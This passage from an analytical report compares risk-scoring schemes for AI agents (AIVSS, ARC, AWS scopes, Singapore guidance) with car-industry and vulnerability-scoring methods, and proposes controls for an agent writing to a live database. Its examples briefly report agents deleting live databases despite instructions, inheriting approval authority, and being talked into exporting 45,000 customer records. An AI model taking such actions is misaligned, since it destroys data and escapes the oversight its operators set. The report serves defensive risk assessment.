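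OWASP tells assessors to consider every system a compromised agent could reach. That instruction doesn't fit well with FIRST's definition of a base score, and it can lead assessors to count one fact twice. In the tool-misuse scenario, the agent's links to internal development systems raise both the base score and the tools and multi-agent factors.

### Why the AIVSS formula is a soft "or"

The formula has a simpler form when the threat multiplier is 1 and there is no credit for safeguards. Let b be the base score divided by 10 and f the factor sum divided by 10. Then:

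AIVSS ÷ 10 = b + (1 − b) × f

= b + f − bf

= 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)

The last line is also the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, if their probabilities are b and f. With probabilities of 50% and 60%, for example, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. The formula therefore acts as a soft "or", because either part alone can raise the score to the maximum. Even with the default multiplier of 0.97, a flaw that CVSS rates as None, with a base score of 0, would get 9.7 in an agent with the maximum rating on all ten factors.

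Multiplying b by f would give a soft "and", the graded version of a gate. The two can differ greatly, as these examples with a multiplier of 1 show.

| Base score | Factor sum | Soft "or" (AIVSS) | Soft "and" (product, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.9 | 8.1 |

Under the soft "or", a critical flaw in a barely agentic system ties with a trivial flaw in a highly agentic one. This conflicts with OWASP's argument that the agent's design is a force multiplier for the flaw, because multiplying a trivial flaw should leave it fairly trivial. The tie would make sense if the flaw and the design were separate causes of harm, each sufficient by itself.

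A plain product would also fail, because it would rate a critical flaw in ordinary software near zero. Raising the base score by a percentage would fit the argument better. If the factors could raise a base score by up to 50%, with a cap of 10, the assistant with the manipulated goal would go from 2.1 to 2.8 instead of 7.1. The 50% is arbitrary, and choosing a better figure would require data on losses.

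### Adding levels that have only an order

Adding up the factors relies on equal steps between levels, as does the averaging of scores that OWASP warns against. An agent with four factors at 1 has a sum of 4, and one with nine factors at 0.5 has a sum of 4.5. If the middle level were worth 0.4, the second sum would be 3.6 and the order would reverse. The scoring guide defines each level but gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4.

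The research agent stays ahead of the database agent at any value of the middle level between 0 and 1, but their order depends on how the factors are weighted relative to each other. If full marks on autonomy and tools were worth 2.5 points each, and half marks 1.25, the database agent would lead by 7 to 6.75.

MI9's index has the same difficulty. On its memory scale, 2 means persistent memory with selective updates, and 3 means layered memory that also forgets and consolidates what it stores. The index counts the step from 2 to 3 the same as the step from no memory to memory within one session, although an agent that forgets old material might be safer.

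### When a weakest link is the right model

Srivastava and Sah avoid adding levels by taking a maximum. They rate automation from 0 to 1 on three dimensions: how far the system decides without a person, how hard it is for a person to override it, and how slowly anyone detects a failure. The overall automation level is the highest of the three:

A = max(decision, override, detection)

They call this a weakest-link principle and recommend it when any single dimension can lead to unchecked harm. They mention the mean and the product as alternatives, but they say the product is low only when every dimension is low, which is true of the maximum instead. If the dimensions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is about 0.08, while the maximum is 0.9.

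Srivastava and Sah also defend the maximum as consistent with layered defence, in which several safeguards stand between a failure and the harm. But layered defence is a better argument for using a product. If human approval misses 10% of failures and a later check independently misses 10% of those, 1% get through both, whereas a maximum would suggest 10%.

A weakest link is the right model when several separate routes lead to the same harm, because closing one leaves the others open. For example, PocketOS's coding agent could still erase the live database from a test environment because its access token gave it another route.

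The three automation dimensions seem to need both rules. Detecting a failure helps only if someone can then stop the agent, and being able to stop it helps only if someone notices the failure, so the worse of the two sets the limit. Approval before an action is a separate barrier. This suggests a different formula:

A = decision × max(override, detection)

Suppose an agent needs approval for its actions (0.5) and is easy to stop (0.2), but its failures go unnoticed for hours (0.9). This formula gives 0.45, while the maximum of all three gives 0.9. Neither number is a probability. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that researchers still need to test how much the choice of rule matters. Safety engineers draw such combinations as fault trees, which link an accident to its possible causes through "and" and "or" junctions.

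### Precedents from cars and factories

Carmakers rate hazards using a sum with gates. Under ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability). Controllability refers to control by the driver, not the car's electronics, and runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

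Engineers then look up an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which guides the safety requirements for the system. The lowest result, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough. The lookup grid reproduced in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* is equivalent to adding the three numbers.

| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM |
| 7 | A |
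| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D |

However, a zero on any scale removes the event from the process, whatever the other two numbers are. The research agent would also drop out if an assessor gave it S0, however much memory it had. That rating could be wrong, because a read-only assistant can still leak data, as EchoLeak showed.

Adding ordinal levels can be reasonable if each step represents roughly the same multiple. For example, if each step meant a tenfold increase, adding the levels would be equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, because log(x × y) = log x + log y. But the result would measure risk, not severity. An event rated S3, E1 and C3 gets the same ASIL as one rated S1, E3 and C3, although only the first could be fatal. The S rating is still needed to tell how bad the event would be.

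Manufacturers have moved away from multiplication in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for listing the ways a part or process could fail. Engineers used to rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number of up to 1,000. A high detection rating means that checks will probably miss the fault. Quality Digest gives an example of how multiplying the ratings can go wrong.

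| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that can kill the customer | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Fault that causes minor annoyance | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The older method dealt with this through a gate that required attention for any severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the product. In 2019, the car industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a table of action priorities. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. SAE International, an engineering standards body, added the newer method to its FMEA standard in 2021.

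In Narayanan and Nagaraj's score for financial agents, human approval can offset even the highest impact. This is the weakness that FMEA's designers tried to remove.

### Ranking whole combinations

CVSS also used to rely on a formula. As Mell and colleagues recount, the designers of version 3 sorted a sample of real flaws into five severity levels and chose a range of scores for each level. They then looked for an equation that would put each flaw in its range. The equation failed for some flaws, and the specification allowed an error of up to 0.5 points.

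NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support* describes version 4.0 as having "a different methodology for determining severity". Experts compared the 270 sets of flaws in pairs, and FIRST ranked the sets using the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. A set moved up the order when experts judged it more severe than the one it was paired with. Five experts marked the boundaries between the severity bands, and FIRST averaged their choices. It then grouped neighbouring sets to fit the scores available in each band, and added small adjustments so that changing any metric changes the score.

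CERT/CC dispenses with the numbers in its own implementation of version 4.0, which uses decision tables to assign a severity band.

Ranking whole combinations of levels can show that two properties are much worse together than separately, which a sum of separate levels cannot do. The method would be practical for agents because experts could group the 59,049 possible combinations of the ten AIVSS factors into, say, 30 typical profiles and compare all 435 pairs. The ranking would still record expert opinion about severity and would need testing against losses.

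### Fitting the rule to outcomes

The developers of EPSS derived their rule from data. CERT/CC dates the start of the project to 2019, a year after publishing its own criticisms of CVSS. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company that now supports the model, describes how EPSS grew from a spreadsheet with 16 variables to a machine-learning model with about 1,500 by version 3. The developers now collect evidence of attackers exploiting about 12,000 flaws each month.

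Empirical Security compared two ways of deciding which flaws to fix, setting the EPSS threshold to catch roughly the same share of exploited flaws as the other method.

| | Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | Fix flaws with high EPSS scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exploited flaws fixed | 74.6% | About the same |
| Share of all flaws that need fixing | 50.7% | 6% |
| Share of fixes that address exploited flaws | 6% | 47% |

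Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports results on a measure of ranking quality where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data.

EPSS shows how well a fitted rule can predict the likelihood that a flaw will be exploited, but it does not estimate how much damage the exploitation will cause. Copying the approach for agents would also require far more data. The main set of the Agent Incident Registry has only 81 records of realised harm, compared with thousands of exploited flaws a month. A fitted rule also needs regular updates. Version 3 of EPSS lost a little accuracy over two years, and agent designs are changing quickly.

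### A gated flowchart tested on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried a series of gates on real cases. Their flowchart rates incidents after they happen, not agents before deployment, and decides whether an incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident in scope?
3. Does it belong to a short list that always needs escalation, such as the theft of a model's weights or the developer's loss of control?
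4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Is the harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a wider weakness?

The possible results are escalating the incident, issuing an alert or discarding it. Gomez and colleagues considered autonomy as a criterion but left it out as "not independently sufficient", because the loss-of-control condition already covers the aspects of autonomy that matter for escalation.

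They escalated five of the ten incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One alert concerned an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, from which researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. The actual harm was only level 2 or 3, but it could have reached level 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited the weakness. The near-miss criterion worked well as a gate here because it flagged the incident for its potential harm.

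The severity gate did badly on two incidents that regulators had clearly treated as severe. In one, people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other concerned psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Each incident scored level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4 in any, and the flowchart could not combine the categories.

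Gomez and colleagues escalated both incidents by grouping many smaller events and judging their total harm severe. But the written definitions of the severity levels did not support that judgement. A way to add up different harms would have helped, since several moderate harms can amount to a severe one.

Another drawback of gates at the start of a flowchart is that a single "no" ends the assessment. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because AI was not a cause of the shooting. Whether these were mistakes depends on what the flowchart is meant to catch. The test has no independent set of correct answers, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

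### Different rules for likelihood and consequences

The natural way to estimate the likelihood of harm is to multiply the probabilities of the steps along each route, then calculate the chance that at least one route succeeds (a soft "or"). Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting instructions in front of an agent, the model has a 10% chance of following them, and reviewers have a 50% chance of missing the resulting action. The attack then succeeds 1% of the time. If a second, independent route succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. The AIVSS formula has the right form for combining routes, but its inputs are severity and design scores, not probabilities.

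The best starting point for rating consequences is the maximum across the actions an agent can take, rather than across its design traits. A single tool that can delete live records may determine the worst outcome, and adding another read-only tool usually doesn't change it. A gate on irreversible changes to live data is a simpler version of the same idea.

Sums and products can still help estimate consequences if they use real quantities. When one incident causes $2 million in lost records and $200,000 in lost sales, the total loss is $2.2 million. When an agent repeats a mistake, the loss is the cost of each action multiplied by the number of actions the agent takes before someone stops it. Autonomy can therefore increase severity when each repetition adds damage, as with false payments, but it matters much less when the first action does all the harm.

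To see which rule fits best, researchers could compare losses across four groups of failures, divided by whether the agent acted without approval and whether it could change live data. The table gives hypothetical typical losses under three rules. In this example, each property raises the loss tenfold under the sum.

| Rule | Neither property | Only acts without approval | Only can change live data | Both |
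|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of levels | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Gate | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

One ratio distinguishes the three patterns:

(loss with both × loss with neither) ÷ (loss with only one × loss with only the other)

The ratio is 1 for the sum, 100 for the gate and 0.01 for the maximum. If losses vary as widely as in the earlier sample-size calculation, researchers would need about 42 failures in each of the four groups, or 168 in total, to detect a tenfold departure from 1. They would need about 185 in each group to detect a threefold departure. The agents would also need to do similar work, so that differences in their tasks did not distort the comparison.

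Red-team tests could provide an earlier answer. Researchers could build four versions of one agent, give them the same tasks on a copy of a company's data, and estimate the loss from each failure in dollars. An ordinal scale would not be enough, because the ratio depends on how far apart the losses are.

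## How controls should follow from a rating

Organisations have to choose controls before anyone has run such tests. They can assign the whole agent to a tier, based on its total score or level, and give every agent in that tier the same safeguards. Or they can attach safeguards to particular properties or actions, so that an agent that can delete files gets a control on deletion whatever its other scores are. Tiers are easier to administer, because a manager who knows an agent's tier also knows which reviews apply. But an agent can be placed in a strict tier because of a property that most of the tier's safeguards don't address.

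### Controls by tier

The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has four tiers, called scopes. AWS illustrates them with an agent that schedules meetings.

| Scope | What the agent may do | Scheduling example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | Read and recommend, along set paths | Suggests times when people are free |
| 2: Prescribed agency | Prepare changes that a person must approve | Sends invitations after approval |
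| 3: Supervised agency | Make changes alone once a person starts the task | Picks a time and sends invitations |
| 4: Full agency | Start tasks by itself and run continuously | Sees in meeting notes that people agreed to meet again, and arranges it |

*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) lists six areas in which safeguards become stricter with each scope: identity, data protection, logging, controls on the agent and its model, limits on what the agent may do, and coordination of its tools. For identity, AWS considers ordinary logins and read-only accounts sufficient in the lower scopes. In the higher scopes, it wants agents to receive credentials only when they need them and to prove their identity continuously.

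The scheduling example shows why a scope is a poor guide to severity. In Scope 4, the scheduling agent would get AWS's most sophisticated safeguards, including automated containment, even though the worst likely outcome is an unwanted meeting. An agent that prepares wire transfers for approval would be only in Scope 2. The four scopes put autonomy and agency (which actions a system may take) on one scale, although AWS distinguishes the two in a separate article and warns there against over-constraining low-risk uses.

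Huang objects to the single scale because it has no good place for a fraud-detection agent that examines millions of transactions a day without supervision but can only flag them. Huang instead proposes a grid, with a score that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 for an agent that only reads, 2 for one that only writes and 3 for one that does both. The second rates autonomy from 1 to 3. The fraud agent scores 3 (1 × 3), the same as an agent that reads and writes but needs approval for every operation (3 × 1).

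Huang's lists of controls are more useful than the score because they do distinguish between these two agents. They limit the fraud agent to 100,000 queries an hour, with an alert if one session touches more than 50,000 customer records, and require a human to approve each complete operation by the read-and-write agent.

ARC has a set of recommended controls for each of its three tiers, and it rates an agent High if any dimension has the top score. Liu and colleagues give documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs as examples for the lowest tier. The middle tier has limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. The highest tier has outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may require the board's approval before deployment. A checklist of other factors, such as personal data and financial transactions, can change the recommended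 controls but not the tier.

Liu and colleagues' own examples show how such packages can miss the main danger. They rate a decision-support system High because it handles regulated data, although it only advises people. They rate a purchasing and payments agent Medium, but that rating depends on giving it the lowest scores for reversibility and action authority. ARC's rubric reserves the lowest action authority score for read-only or advisory agents.

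Liu and colleagues answer the objection that ARC is too restrictive by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build guardrails. This is a good argument for dealing with the high-risk property, but it doesn't show that an adviser with sensitive data needs the same package of controls as a surgical robot just because both would be rated High.

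The research agent with forty read-only tools and the database agent with administrator's rights would fare as follows if nobody approved their actions.

| Scheme | Research agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Closest to Scope 1 | Scope 3, or 4 if it starts by itself |
| Huang's score | 3 | 9 |
| ARC | High | High |

AWS and Huang rate the database agent higher because both consider whether an agent can change anything. Under ARC, long-term memory alone makes the research agent High.

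### Controls by risk or action

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies that deploy agents to assess impact and likelihood separately, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The responsible ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after receiving comments from more than 60 companies.

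| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| The field of use and its tolerance for error | The agent's autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | The complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems it could disrupt | Exposure to external systems that could attack it |
| Scope of actions, such as reading or writing | Reliance on an outside supplier |
| Whether anyone can reverse its actions | The complexity of the whole system |

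IMDA lists autonomy only under likelihood, which is close to the sceptical view of autonomy ratings. But this is an official judgement that IMDA doesn't support with data on losses. IMDA also doesn't weight the factors or add them up.

IMDA prefers fixed technical limits to instructions. It advises companies to block a tool they don't want an agent to use, instead of telling the agent to avoid it, and to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. AWS, by contrast, allows boundaries that adjust themselves at its higher scopes, as long as the agent stays within its intended purpose. If severe harm is the main concern, IMDA's advice seems safer, because these boundaries can adjust in the wrong way.

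One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can grade actions instead of agents. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was practical. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, such as repairing failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

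Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows that the method is workable but not whether it prevents harm. Some of its classifications also look optimistic. For example, Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible and audits a sample of them biweekly. An attacker posing as an employee could use a reset to copy files before the next audit, and reversing the reset would not undo the theft.

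The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, assigns each agent to one of five levels. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, while those at the highest need software that enforces policy while the agents run. The Singapore guidance therefore allows for both designs.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) goes furthest in attaching controls to individual risks. Its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, and is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' ARC despite the shared abbreviation. Developers list what an agent can do, such as running code or managing files, and look up the risks that come with each capability. They then rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. If both ratings reach the organisation's thresholds, they apply the controls listed for that risk. Some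 controls are mandatory, some are standard but adaptable, and some are best practice for high-risk systems.

For a hypothetical research agent, Khoo and colleagues start with 38 possible risks, keep 10 and arrive at 17 controls. For a hypothetical coding agent, they start with 48 risks and keep 25, partly because the agent's owner set a lower threshold. One of the 25 is the deletion of database tables. They rate its impact at only 3 because the agent works in a test environment, and its likelihood at 4 because Replit's agent had already deleted a database.

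Unlike a tier, this method gives a reason for each control. But its double threshold can drop the risks with the highest impact. If the thresholds for impact and likelihood were both 3, a company would keep a risk rated 3 for both but drop one rated 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, even if that risk were the loss of every customer record. A simple fix is to keep every risk with an impact of 5, much as the older car-industry method required attention for any severity of 9 or 10.

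Lists of separate risks can also miss those that arise when capabilities interact, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that such risks can remain even after a company has applied the controls. A check for the lethal trifecta would catch one such interaction. The method also takes time to set up, and GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* allows an organisation 6 to 12 months to adapt it. Khoo and colleagues leave the empirical validation of their risks and controls to future work.

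### When safeguards lower the rating

In AIVSS, safeguards also change the rating. After adding the agent's uplift to the base score, the assessor multiplies the total by a mitigation factor.

| Safeguards | Factor | Highest possible score | Highest possible band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 1.00 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Partial: incomplete, hard to enforce or not realistically tested | 0.83 | 8.3 | High |
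| Strong: tested and consistently enforceable | 0.67 | 6.7 | Medium |

A flaw with strong safeguards can therefore never be rated High, and one with partial safeguards can never be rated Critical. Even a safeguard that nobody can reliably enforce rules out a Critical rating.

The rating of a system's safeguards can affect its score more than all ten agent factors together. In OWASP's tool-misuse scenario, removing all ten factors would lower the score only from 9.9 to 9.4, while rating the safeguards as strong would lower it to 6.6. For any base score above about 6.6, moving from weak to strong safeguards lowers a fully agentic system's score by more than removing all ten factors would. With strong safeguards, all ten of OWASP's examples would be rated Medium.

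OWASP assumes safeguards are weak unless the assessor can show otherwise, because safeguards for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. The floor of 0.67 reflects its view that some risk always remains. The designers chose this value by consensus. OWASP calls it a "provisional anchor" and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

These reasons explain why strong safeguards shouldn't reduce the score to zero, but not why they should guarantee a Medium rating, since many safeguards make harm rarer without making it milder. Some safeguards also count twice. If a person must approve every action, the agent scores 0 for autonomy, and the assessor may credit the same approval again through the mitigation factor.

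OWASP suggests that a committee use AIVSS scores, along with its own judgement, to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. The classification then determines how much review and testing the agent needs. If the committee uses the final score, which gives credit for safeguards, an agent with strong safeguards could get less of the testing that would show whether they still work. A company can avoid this by choosing controls based on the score before mitigation and using the lower final score only to describe the remaining risk.

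### How well human approval works

Most of these schemes rely on human approval for an agent's riskiest actions, but research on older kinds of automation gives some reason for caution. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on people working with automated systems. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but people did worse when it failed. The decline was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as an agent does when it proposes a command.

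Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later questioned whether this trade-off occurs in complex real work. They studied trained nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulation and did not find it. Onnasch and several co-authors replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The dispute matters less for agents because earlier research on supervision mostly concerned trained operators of systems with fixed functions, as Wang and colleagues point out. Many people who approve an agent's actions are ordinary users who have given it an open-ended task.

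In a recent Anthropic experiment with permission requests, paid testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the automatic check. If the two made their mistakes independently, using both would let through about 9.5% (0.864 × 0.11), so human approval would add very little to the automatic check. However, the testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own data, and the experiment covered coding, not payments or medical records.

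In Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can limit a mistake that unfolds over an hour, but it doesn't help when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds.

People might review approval requests more carefully if they received fewer of them. If an owner required approval only for irreversible calls, and these made up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's data, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need about eight approvals a day instead of 1,000. The Anthropic experiment didn't test whether this would improve review, because it didn't vary the number of requests.

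Wang and colleagues describe several ways an approval step can fail. The agent may skip it, or inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to give approval, as Amazon's Kiro did. People may approve everything by habit. The step may also be missing for the one action that matters. At a financial services firm, someone induced an agent to export 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration, and the export required no approval.

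Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on lower autonomy, because every kind of failure in their study occurred at both levels. With less autonomy, a failure is more often a wrong answer that a person might act on, whereas a more autonomous agent may have already made a change. These cases show that neither lower autonomy nor approval is sufficient, but not how often approval works, because an action that a reviewer stopped would rarely become a public incident.

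An organisation can check its own reviewers by tracking how often they overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Both measures are included in LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary of the Singapore guidance. But a low refusal rate is hard to interpret. If an agent proposes one dangerous action in 1,000, a perfect reviewer refuses only one more request than a careless reviewer who approves them all. Planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, is more informative. Out of 20 planted requests, a reviewer who catches 90% would refuse about 18, while one who performs like Anthropic's testers would refuse about three.

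### An agent with write access to a live database

Suppose an agent reads a live database of 200,000 customer records and suggests corrections, which an employee enters. The company now wants the agent to make the corrections itself.

Under AIVSS, the agent's scores for autonomy and tools might each rise from 0 to 1, which would raise its factor sum from, say, 3 to 5. For a flaw with a base score of 6.0, the final score would rise from 7.2 to 7.9, and both are High. The new access should also raise the base score, because an attacker could now destroy data. With a base score of 8.7, which OWASP gives for misuse of an administrator's credentials, the final score is 9.3, or Critical. But if the assessor judges the safeguards strong, the final score falls to 6.3, which is lower than the read-only agent's 7.2 without safeguards.

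The change in access is a good reason for a review, but the company can't use the score to choose controls. To choose them, it needs a list of everything the agent's credentials allow, including actions nobody intends the agent to take. Five controls follow from such a list, though the kind of evidence for them varies.

| Control | Main support | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Block irreversible actions | Incidents in which agents ignored written instructions | Which actions count as irreversible |
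| Narrow the tools | A test in which a tool filter cut harmful runs from 27 of 55 to 1 of 55 | How much the agent may change, and how fast |
| Keep a recoverable backup | An incident in which an agent erased a database and its backups | How much recent work the company can afford to lose |
| Log every change | Mainly the reasoning that earlier detection leaves less to repair | What to record and how often to check it |
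| Re-rate after changes | Tests in which models with the same tools behaved very differently | Which changes need a full review |

The hard limit should be set in the database's permissions. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, which is why the code freeze did not stop Replit's agent. The company should give this agent its own account, which cannot delete records or tables or change permissions. A separate account also prevents the agent from inheriting an engineer's permissions.

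Even if the agent can't delete records, a single faulty update could replace every customer's address with the same one. The company should replace the general database command with a tool that corrects one field in one record at a time, up to 50 records an hour. If an employee checks the results every eight hours, the agent can damage at most 400 of the 200,000 records between checks. Larger batches would need approval from someone who can see the old and new values, and the system should reject them if no approver is available.

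This improvement would barely change the AIVSS score. Narrower tools might lower the tools factor from 1 to 0.5, but with a base score of 8.7, the result would still round to 9.3. The score would reflect the 500-fold reduction in records at risk only if the assessor lowered the base score or claimed credit for mitigation.

The backup needs separate credentials so that the agent can't erase it, and staff should practise restoring from it. If the company makes 3,000 legitimate changes a day, restoring a nightly copy could lose up to 3,000 of them, while restoring an hourly copy could lose up to about 125 if changes were spread evenly over the day. A history of each record is better for small mistakes, because staff can reverse the agent's 400 corrections without erasing other people's work. Neither a backup nor a history can undo a leak or recover a parcel that has already gone to the wrong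 address.

The log should contain the old and new values, the instruction behind each change and the name of anyone who approved it, and the agent should not be able to alter it. Logging would not have prevented the export of 45,000 customer records, since the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left. But if someone reads the log, they can notice a series of bad corrections sooner.

OWASP recommends reassessing an agent after material changes to its tools, model, memory or connections, after new kinds of attack appear, and at scheduled reviews. Fully reassessing it after every prompt edit would be impractical, so the Singapore guidance, as LatticeFlow AI summarises it, allows a light review for minor edits and requires an immediate one for critical changes. For this agent, new credentials, a new tool or a new model should count as critical. Before each release, testers should try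 the forbidden actions on a copy of the database to confirm that the limits hold. The company can also automatically compare the agent's current permissions each day with those in its last rating, which would reveal any access someone added without asking for a review.
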